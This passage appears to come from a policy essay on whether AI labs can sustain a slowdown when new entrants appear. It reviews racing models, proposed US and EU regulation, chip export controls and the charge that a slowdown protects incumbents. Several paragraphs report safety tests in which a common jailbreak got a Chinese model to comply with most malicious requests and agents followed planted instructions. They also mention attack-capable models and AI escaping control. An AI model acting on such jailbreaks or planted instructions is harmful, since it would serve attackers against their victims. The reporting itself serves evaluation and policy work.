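Fudenberg and Koh worked out when this happens. Their model has two firms from the start and no later entrants, so applying it to newcomers is an inference.

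### A race against a safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to increase its capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

A disaster can strike at any time, but only while the frontier is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold, and it never falls as that distance grows. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up with them.

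A firm with capability *x* whose rival has capability *y* earns exp(*ax* − *by*), where exp is the exponential function. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *a*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *b*. Because *a* is greater than *b*, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose both firms are on the threshold. They can pace, which here means advancing at speed *g*, and stay safe forever while their profits grow at rate *g*(*a* − *b*). Or they can race, so that their profits grow at rate *a* − *b* but the frontier gets further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing as the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise.

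| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | racing only |
| from (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) to (1 − *g*)*a* | both pacing and racing |
| above (1 − *g*)*a* | pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. If the danger is smaller than that, both prefer to race. The upper cutoff is the extra growth one firm gets by racing when its choice has no effect on the other's speed. If the danger is larger than that, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that always races.

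Tacit restraint matters most between the cutoffs, where each firm paces because a breach would set off a race that both would regret. Fudenberg and Koh show that a trigger strategy can sustain pacing if both firms prefer it to a joint race and the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. When the effective hazard is above that cutoff, a leader would not want to carry out the threat to race forever, so the threat is no longer credible. But the firms don't need it, because fear of the disaster restrains them. Hidden internal models can make pacing fail between the cutoffs but not above them, where each firm can keep to speed *g* whatever it learns about the other.

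Firms that fear disaster do not always choose the safest path. If the hazard is constant and both firms are very patient, each can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing.

### What a slowdown is worth to the leader

One of the paper's examples sets *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = ½, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0. The discount rate *r* is 3, and the hazard rises in a straight line with distance, steeply enough to make the effective hazard 0.9. Pacing and racing are therefore both stable. For each unit of current profit, two firms that are level on the threshold get

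- from pacing for ever: 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)) = 1/2.5 = 0.4
- from racing for ever: 1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + 0.9) = 1/2.9 = 0.345

Joint pacing is worth 16 percent more than racing to both developers, but they could still end up racing because neither can bring about joint pacing by slowing down alone.

Fudenberg and Koh then consider a case where one firm has a small lead. The leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival, at 0.10, is racing to catch up. If the leader paces, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. The value of the slowdown depends on what the rival does next. The paper reports the first two values in the table, and the third follows from the same formulas.

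| The leader | The rival | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| races throughout | races throughout | 0.3448 |
| paces until the rival is level, then races | races throughout | 0.3396 |
| paces throughout | races until level, then paces | 0.3699 |

Slowing down lowers the leader's value by about 1.5 percent if the rival never stops racing, but raises it by about 7 percent if the rival holds back after catching up. The leader should therefore slow down if it sees at least a 17 percent chance that the rival will hold back. This assumes that the leader can tell immediately if the rival keeps racing, and can then resume racing itself.

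A longer lead makes waiting less attractive to the leader because, with these numbers, its profits stay flat while it waits, and a longer wait delays the benefit of joint pacing. Once the lead exceeds about 0.29, the leader would rather race forever than start waiting now, even if it were certain the rival would pace. The follower therefore has a reason to hurry, since a smaller gap makes the leader more willing to wait.

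### What follows for an entrant

In this model, a follower below the frontier adds no risk, so an incumbent can let a newcomer catch up without making a disaster more likely, although it loses some profit as the newcomer improves. Once the newcomer catches up, it has a reason to stop there, because from then on it would be setting the frontier and the danger would depend on its own choices. A slowdown could therefore outlast the incumbents' lead, whereas in the pessimist's calculation it bought time only until an entrant caught up.

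The result about long leads seems to imply that a distant newcomer is worse for restraint than a close one, but this probably reflects the profit formula more than the AI industry. In that formula, a follower's progress reduces the leader's profits by the same percentage whether the follower is far behind or almost level. In practice, a startup with few customers would hardly reduce an incumbent's profits, so the incumbent would lose little by waiting for it.

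Impatience favours racing in the model, but only if the hazard rises with distance above the threshold. If the hazard is constant there, the discount rate does not affect whether pacing or racing is stable, because impatience reduces the weight of the extra future profit and the future danger equally. If the hazard rises, the early part of a race is the safest, and an impatient firm cares mostly about that part. In the example, raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 reduces the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 0.47, which rules out lasting joint pacing. An entrant that hoped to sell itself within a year or two might see the danger in the same way, but the model gives both firms the same discount rate, so it does not cover the case where only one is impatient.

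Faster safety research helps too. If *g* were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger would restrain both firms. But faster safety research doesn't guarantee restraint. When the hazard rises in a straight line, racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, comes closest to a result about several competitors. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rivals see it stop at once. At some level of capability, a firm would rather stop than continue, even if its rival stayed where it was, so no firm goes past that level. With two firms left, each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop as well. The same reasoning extends to any number of firms. If the argument applies to AI, one more competitor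 need not lead to disaster, provided that everyone can see who has stopped and knows that the others are rational.

The incumbents' statements fit the region in which both outcomes are stable. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. He replied "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. Above the upper cutoff, they would have had a reason to slow down while they were ahead, even if their competitors did not pause.

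### A moratorium between states

In the Fudenberg and Koh model, the two firms differ only in their starting positions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the difference between a frontrunner and a laggard. Its players are two states that choose once, at the same time, whether to race towards superintelligence or accept a moratorium. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system, which ruins both states.

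Whether a state pauses depends on *C*, the cost of that catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely. If *C* is 1, the catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. The other quantities are *W*, the winner's advantage over a safe loser, from 0 to 1; *s*, a racing state's chance of staying in control (0.85); σ, the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible; and *q*, the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. With *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, a state pauses

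- alongside a rival that pauses, if *C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1
- even though its rival races, if *C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1

The table gives the lowest value of *C* at which the state would pause in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both choose alike | Frontrunner, if laggard pauses | Laggard, if frontrunner pauses | Frontrunner, if laggard races | Laggard, if frontrunner races |
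|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 88% | 0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

If the states are level and *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, joint pausing and joint racing are both stable, much as in the middle region of the firms' model. Roussel and colleagues call this Trust. With a larger gap, the laggard needs to fear the catastrophe far more than the frontrunner does. In the last row, a *C* of 2 makes the frontrunner pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to take advantage of the pause. The researchers call this Subversion, and it is the most obvious danger a new entrant poses to a cautious incumbent.

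With these numbers, however, even a state with almost no chance of winning would join a pausing frontrunner once *C* reached about 4.2. A smaller prize for the winner lowers every threshold. If the states are level, more uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also lowers the thresholds, and doubling σ reduces them to about 0.8 for pausing together and 2.2 for pausing alone.

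The states choose only once, so neither can respond to the other's breach, and the model is about whether fear alone would restrain a state. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain. They also acknowledge that the losing state might build superintelligence anyway, a possibility the model rules out.

They argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, but in their formulas the condition on the laggard's perception is the harder one to meet. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for such a moratorium.

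### When waiting gives no protection

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared catastrophe does not deter anyone once a winner-takes-all race to AGI is under way. A simplified example shows why. Suppose the first developer to deploy AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs everybody *D*. Otherwise it wins a prize of 10, and its rival gets nothing. If the rival is about to deploy, then

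- waiting is worth −0.3*D*
- deploying first is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3*D* = 7 − 0.3*D*

Deploying first is better by 7 no matter how large *D* is, because the developer faces the same disaster either way. Tan calls this the cancellation effect, and it does not depend on how patient the players are. Tan also finds that a larger *D* widens the range of conditions in which developers deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

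But if waiting would persuade the rival to wait too, both get 0, and deploying first is better only if *D* is below about 23. The size of the disaster matters again, so the disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is largely about whether one developer's restraint changes what the other does. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, and the leader can make the world safer for a while by slowing down alone.

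Whether an entrant restrains itself depends largely on what it expects the incumbents to do. If it thinks they will soon deploy something decisive, it has no safety to gain by holding back, but if it sees them holding back, it knows that the next increase in danger would be its own doing. Winner-takes-all is also a strong assumption, and it fits poorly with an industry in which several companies have traded places at the frontier.

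### Whether only the leader is dangerous

The argument so far has assumed that only the leader creates danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model the risk as a disaster that strikes when technology crosses some unknown level, so a follower can safely pass any level that the leader has already passed without disaster.

This argument works only if two equally capable models are equally dangerous. Suppose the incumbents know how to control models up to a capability of 10 and hold the frontier there. If a newcomer skips their safety methods and can control models only up to 5, its model at 8 is three units above its own threshold. The formal model gives both firms the same threshold, so it assumes that every developer has and uses the same safety knowledge.

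*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) drops the assumption and lets a catastrophe start at any laboratory. In its main scenario, which is illustrative and not a forecast, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common limit on research would lengthen that period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4 percent. One laboratory that adopted the limit alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only part of the way.

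Entry then makes things worse in both cases Gan considers. If the industry's total hazard at a given level of research effort doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, adding laboratories makes each one race harder, because each considers only the part of the added hazard that it bears itself. If every new laboratory brings its own hazard, each may slow down, but total risk still rises in the calibrated cases.

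In Gan's model, open development has the opposite effect if every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. No laboratory can get ahead, and each one's research advances them all, so they all slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. Real open-weight projects are much less open than this, because they publish after a delay and keep some research private.

Tests of existing models also suggest that followers can add danger. On 30 September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. American reference models complied with 8 percent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, repeats the 94 percent figure. CAISI also found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those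 built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their tasks.

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and CAISI published its results with a statement from the commerce secretary celebrating American dominance, so neither source is disinterested. The 94 percent figure is also for a 2025 model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found more mixed results for a newer Chinese model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software but had no openly malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did. CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

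A model can be well behind the frontier and still do damage. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on the simulated company network, it completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The best publicly released American models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, with their safeguards turned off for the test. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small and poorly protected networks. An attacker might still do more with Kimi K3 than with the stronger models, because its weights are public.

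These tests weaken the premise more for misuse than for loss of control. A follower's model that helps criminals break into companies adds danger today, even if the frontier doesn't advance. But this harm falls mainly on the victims and leaves the AI industry in business, so the follower has much less reason to hold back than it would if it risked a disaster that destroyed its own profits. The premise is more plausible for a system that escapes control because it is more capable than any before it. A leader that slows down would reduce this danger even if many weaker developers kept going, unless one of them carelessly lost control of a less capable system.

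### An entrant that doubts the danger

Shared danger restrains an entrant only if the entrant believes in it. In the Fudenberg and Koh model, both firms know the true hazard, but an entrant might estimate it to be lower. The worked example suggests how much lower that estimate can be before restraint fails. The incumbents face an effective hazard of 0.9. An entrant that estimates it at 0.5 or more prefers joint pacing to a joint race, so its estimate can be lower by almost half and it will still be willing to pace. An entrant with an estimate below 0.5 prefers the joint race, so threatening it with one won't deter it.

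Some entrants will probably be in the second group, since a slowdown attracts founders who think it unnecessary. Once such an entrant has caught up with the incumbents and keeps racing, the incumbents can do little to reduce the danger by slowing down, because the entrant now sets the frontier.

Before that, a leader that slows down at least makes the world safer for a while. In the example, slowing down cost the leader only 1.5 percent of its value. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to society. An incumbent that cared even a little about the public might therefore accept the loss.

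The incumbents may also not know what a newcomer believes. *Racing to Ruin* examines firms that suspect each other of being a type that never stops racing. With little trust, they race until disaster strikes, which is certain to happen in that model. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to ruin. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. So a newcomer that took the danger seriously could still end up in a disastrous race if the incumbents could not tell that it did.

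Better monitoring doesn't always solve this. At moderate trust, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait until it sees the other stop, which can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once. That equilibrium returns only when detection is faster still. Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed would help most if they could report a newcomer's decision to stop almost immediately.

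Convincing newcomers of the danger might be more effective than threatening them. The Hugging Face attack helped to change Amodei's mind, and a similar incident could change an entrant's. Tan expects smaller disasters to have no such effect, because they leave the winner's prize intact. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that players' unsafe choices reflected their early moves, their responses to the opponent and their fear of falling behind, as well as their appetite for risk. A newcomer usually starts behind, so it might accept that the danger is real and race anyway.

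## The case that only law and control of supplies can bind entrants

A newcomer that doubts the danger and does its own research has no reason to slow down when the incumbents do. Advocates of regulation conclude that someone must be able to stop it or make racing unprofitable, and that only governments have the means. A government can penalise developers that race, or deny them the chips they need to start.

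### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty that arrives while the entrant is still racing changes its best reply, so it can deter even a short-run player. Suppose an entrant earns *g* more by racing than by pacing, regulators catch a racing developer with probability *p*, and the penalty is *F*. The entrant paces if

*pF* > *g*, or *F* > *g*/*p*.

If a racer gains 8 and has an even chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 16 to deter racing. If regulators catch only one racer in ten, the penalty must exceed 80.

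The discount factor affects this condition only if the penalty comes late. An entrant with a discount factor of 0.3 that expects to pay one round later is deterred only by a penalty above 53, instead of 16, and one that cares only about the current round ignores a delayed penalty of any size. This weakens Zuckerberg's argument that liability already gives developers enough reason to be careful, because lawsuits can take years, and by then a startup's founders may have sold it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness but also need regulation.

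A fine also can't take more than the entrant owns. If a startup has assets of 10 and regulators catch it half the time, it expects to lose at most 5, however large the fine, so it will race for a gain of 8. Blocking the release of its model avoids part of this problem by taking away the gain. The entrant then earns its 8 half the time and loses what it spent on training the other half, so it should pace if that spending exceeds 8. The high cost of frontier training therefore makes a blocked release a more effective threat.

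Licensing requirements and chip controls apply even earlier, before the entrant starts. The government doesn't have to guess how much the entrant would gain from racing, because the entrant can't race unless it finds another source of compute. But an entrant that expects a licensing rule next year has a reason to start training now.

### What Amodei's five principles would cover

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the federal law that Amodei outlined in November:

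1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or licensed third parties test the models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
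5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match.

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A small startup would be exempt until about the point where it began to threaten the incumbents' restraint. The law would then bind it even though it had never agreed to hold back.

The second principle goes further than Amodei's earlier proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared AI models with aircraft and called for mandatory outside tests of any model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block the deployment of a model that failed. An entrant could still have raced in private under that proposal. Power over internal training closes this gap, provided regulators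 know the training is happening.

The fifth principle is close to a legal version of the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It also addresses newcomers that skip the leaders' safety methods, because each company would have to show that its own safeguards had kept up. The rules would still not cover a careless developer well behind the frontier.

Amodei's fourth and most novel proposal is what he calls a speed limit, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version without waiting for a law. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January.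 Amodei calls this delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days roughly shows how much further Anthropic would go if its rivals had to do the same. Häggström finds this indefensible and argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. This moral criticism doesn't solve the strategic problem, since an entrant need not follow a company that stops alone.

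Even the longer wait, 60 days, would delay superintelligence by much less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added waiting periods to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were short because companies would continue their research with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

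A delay of 126 days is also longer than the 93 days by which Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro trailing the frontier in December. If Moonshot stayed outside the law, kept its old pace and did not depend on copying, it would reach superintelligence about a month before the companies that obeyed. A speed limit in one country therefore needs either a longer lead or some way to slow the followers. Amodei wants to restrain China by other means, and he backs three bills that would tighten chip controls.

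### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with support from both parties, is the most detailed attempt so far. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | anyone who has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | publish a report on each new model, report safety incidents |
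| Large | also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register |
| Very large | also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | let a licensed outside body assess its safety continuously |

The lowest tier has no revenue floor, so it would cover a startup that had raised a lot of money but sold nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, whose valuation it gives as $32 billion. But a company without revenue would stay in that tier however much it spent, and would need neither a safety framework nor an audit.

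Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation lasting a year would cost up to $365 million, and with a 50 percent chance of detection, the expected cost would be about $180 million. A startup worth $32 billion would still profit if the violation raised its value by more than 0.6 percent. The fine would also apply only to missing reports or audits, so a developer that completed its paperwork could advance as fast as it liked.

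One section of the bill does affect speed. It lets the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal requires a fresh finding. A developer that defied both orders could be fined $10 million a day, up to $1.35 billion per violation, and wilful defiance would be a crime. The threat of criminal charges might deter founders whose company had no money left to pay a fine.

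The chance of detection, *p*, would be lowest for entrants. Only the outside bodies that assess the top tier must refer an imminent risk to the secretary, and *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that this tier contains about five companies. The bill gives regulators no power to subpoena anyone or demand documents. For a newcomer, *p* would therefore depend mostly on what the company chose to report about itself, which would do little to deter a developer that meant to cheat.

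Thresholds based on compute create another gap. The bill's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about two thirds of that, and Kimi K2.5 needed only about a seventeenth, so on those figures neither would count as a frontier model. Regulators could raise the threshold but not lower it, so more entrants would fall below it as training became more efficient. Distillation makes the problem worse. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

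The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considered capable of catastrophic harm, as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, puts the maximum fine at around $20 million a day and calls it "highly affordable" for a company that would otherwise have to stop serving its model. Coverage would also depend on a model's past revenue, so a new entrant's model would start out exempt. Open-weight models would be exempt too, since a developer can't switch off copies that other people run.

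Congress had passed none of these rules when Amodei wrote his November essay. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Instead of legislation, leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier safety with President Trump on 29 September, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The accord is voluntary, and companies founded later will not have signed it.

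The government can sometimes act without a new law, as it did when it held back Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6 in the summer. It might stop an American entrant just as quickly. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects that officials are relying on legally doubtful powers that were not designed for frontier AI, and that the affected company gets no due process. A startup with good lawyers might therefore resist an order long enough to finish training.

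### Europe's fines against the formula

The European Union already has enforceable rules. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

| Provider's yearly turnover | Largest fine | Largest gain it deters, if detection is an even chance |
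|---|---|---|
| none | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| €5 billion | €150 million | €75 million |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €750 million |

The fines deter startups least. To deter a startup that expects to gain €100 million in value by launching before it has met its safety duties, a fine would have to exceed €200 million, over 13 times the maximum. Even a large company's expected loss would be only 1.5 percent of its yearly turnover.

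Losing the European market is a serious threat to a company that sells there, but not to a government programme with no customers in Europe. The AI Act also largely exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. It requires providers to assess and reduce risk but does not limit how fast capabilities may advance. The Act could therefore delay an entrant's launch in Europe while the entrant kept racing at home.

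### Controlling chips

Chip controls put the burden on the seller. Chipmakers and cloud companies expect to stay in business for decades, so a government can punish them later even if the entrant they supply cares only about the short term. They are also fewer and easier to monitor than the developers who might train a model. American states have made little use of this approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's and New York's laws bind only developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, would also have placed duties on compute providers.

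The federal government has gone further with exports. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought in a rule against this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries.

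Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where the US government sees a risk of diversion. Qualifying American companies are exempt. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls.

Several Chinese developers have reported delays. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late and that development would slow. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) adds that Z.AI reportedly postponed its next release because of the latest restrictions, and that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases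 to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad.

If Moonshot is right and each release still brings the same improvement, the company would advance at half its former speed. American companies could then halve their own speed without losing any of their lead.

Most of this evidence comes from what companies say about themselves, and it is too early to measure the effect of a rule that is a few weeks old. Tencent's delay may be due more to earlier controls or ordinary training problems than to the new rule. Chinese companies also have an interest in blaming Washington when they disappoint investors. But EconoTimes reports that the price of controlled chips has risen inside China, which points to a real shortage. A new Chinese company would probably suffer more than Tencent or Alibaba, because it would have no stock of chips from earlier years.

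### Ways around the controls

Smuggling is the most direct way around the controls. One researcher's uncertain estimate, which EconoTimes also reports, is that China's AI computing capacity comes about equally from Chinese-made chips, legally imported chips, and chips obtained by evading the rules. If so, evasion has increased China's capacity by about half. Smuggling seems to have peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the researcher could not tell whether the rules had reduced it or smugglers had become better at hiding it.

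China can also make its own chips. Alibaba plans to train its next model on them, and DeepSeek has already used Huawei's for some training. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, thinks that Chinese chips can run some models but that frontier training still needs the most advanced processors. She expects the gap to widen over the next two years as American companies adopt newer Nvidia chips. But the controls also give Chinese chipmakers more customers, so the controls are likely to work better for a slowdown of a year or two than for one meant to last a decade.

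Better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Moonshot reported a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency for K3. With that gain, a developer could do 25 percent more than before even if controls halved its compute. The leaders can adopt many of the same methods, so this does not necessarily reduce their lead while they keep advancing. But if they hold the frontier at a fixed level, each gain in efficiency reduces the number of chips other developers need to reach it.

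Finally, no country's law reaches every developer. A government can enforce a fine only if it can seize the developer's assets or block its sales, and it can enforce a chip rule only if it controls the suppliers. The United States is in a strong position, with about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power against China's 10 percent, by the same researcher's estimate. Rules that apply everywhere would still require other governments to cooperate. Hassabis suggested in 2025 that an international institute like the International Atomic Energy Agency should monitor unsafe AI projects. Entrants could ignore an international body's standards unless its members refused chips or market access to developers that failed its tests.

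These gaps matter less if the incumbents are already willing to restrain one another. In the earlier example, incumbents with a discount factor of 0.9 would race if the chance of a strong entrant were 40 percent per round. A licensing rule that stopped half of the entrants would cut that chance to 20 percent, low enough for the incumbents to keep pacing. Law may therefore be necessary without having to bind everyone. However, a licence that keeps out newcomers invites the charge that it exists to protect the incumbents.

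### Governments that enter

A government with its own money and chips can ignore most fines and licences. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes another deterrent, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, perhaps with physical attacks on its data centres. Like a fine in the same round, the sabotage would come before the project paid off, so the threat could restrain even an impatient government. The main objection is that rivals would have to know when a project was becoming dangerous, and progress inside a data centre is much harder to see than a missile silo. They might act too late, or attack a harmless project and start a war.

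## The case that entrants protect the public from incumbents

Some critics think the real purpose of both licences and slowdowns is to protect incumbents from competition. In their view, leading companies that agree to slow down and keep others out are behaving like a cartel. They agree with the pessimists that newcomers would break the incumbents' restraint, but they welcome this because they expect newcomers to lower prices and spread power more widely.

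### Who makes the accusation

David Sacks, a former White House AI official, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of regulatory capture. He says Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Sacks compares an AI regulator to the DMV, the office that issues American driving licences, and expects models to wait for approval while Chinese developers carry on. He considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". He accepts voluntary restraint, so he objects to Amodei's framework rather than to tacit restraint itself.

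In his 2023 essay, Andreessen warned of a cartel of AI companies that the government protects from competition by startups and open-source projects. He compared this to Prohibition, which Baptists sincerely supported and bootleggers profited from. On this view, Amodei's sincerity is irrelevant, because sincere people can lend legitimacy to those who profit.

In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller presents small firms as the public's protection against incumbents. He imagines branded drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could reach the market, and he expects mandatory testing to shut out a ten-person AI startup in the same way. He also thinks the next breakthroughs are more likely to come from small developers than from the established laboratories. The events of 2026 only partly support him, because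 Meta and Moonshot were both far larger than a ten-person firm.

Chinese analysts apply the argument to countries as well as companies. In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Zhang Xiaorong of a Beijing technology institute describes the proposed slowdown as an attempt to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University expects audits and testing to slow later entrants more than the leaders, who can absorb the cost. Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics sees the proposal as an effort to preserve American dominance.

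The newspaper points out that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by listing its shares. Anthropic had also signed large contracts for computing power, including more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Zhang suggests that a slowdown would let the company present weaker revenue growth as responsible leadership. However, Kahn reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, so it had little weakness to excuse. The contracts don't settle the question of motive either, because Anthropic could use the computing power to serve existing models to more customers, and spare capacity would also make its threat to race more credible. Global Times has its own interest, because Chinese developers would benefit if the American proposals failed.

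### The open-weight letter

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July letter, defends open-weight models on grounds of both safety and competition. Its signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They say published weights let many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards. In the passages that Willison quotes, they also warn that concentration weakens competition and leaves critical technology in a few hands.

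Mowshowitz replies that the safety argument comes from open-source software and mostly doesn't carry over to open weights. A programmer can read source code, but a trained model consists of billions of numbers that people mostly can't interpret. He also thinks the signatories had commercial motives, and he quotes David Manheim's remark that they look more like "a cartel of incentive-aligned firms" than people taking a moral stand. Nvidia and Microsoft sell the chips and cloud services that people need to run models, so they gain when the models are cheap.

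Those motives don't make the signatories wrong about concentration. But the letter doesn't settle whether the benefits of wider access outweigh the danger from weights that nobody can recall once they are released. Anthropic responded to the letter three days later, saying it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

### Distrust without faith in entry

Dave Karpf shares the suspicion of Amodei's plan but wants a different remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is probably sincere, but observes that every proposal benefits Anthropic and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share listing.

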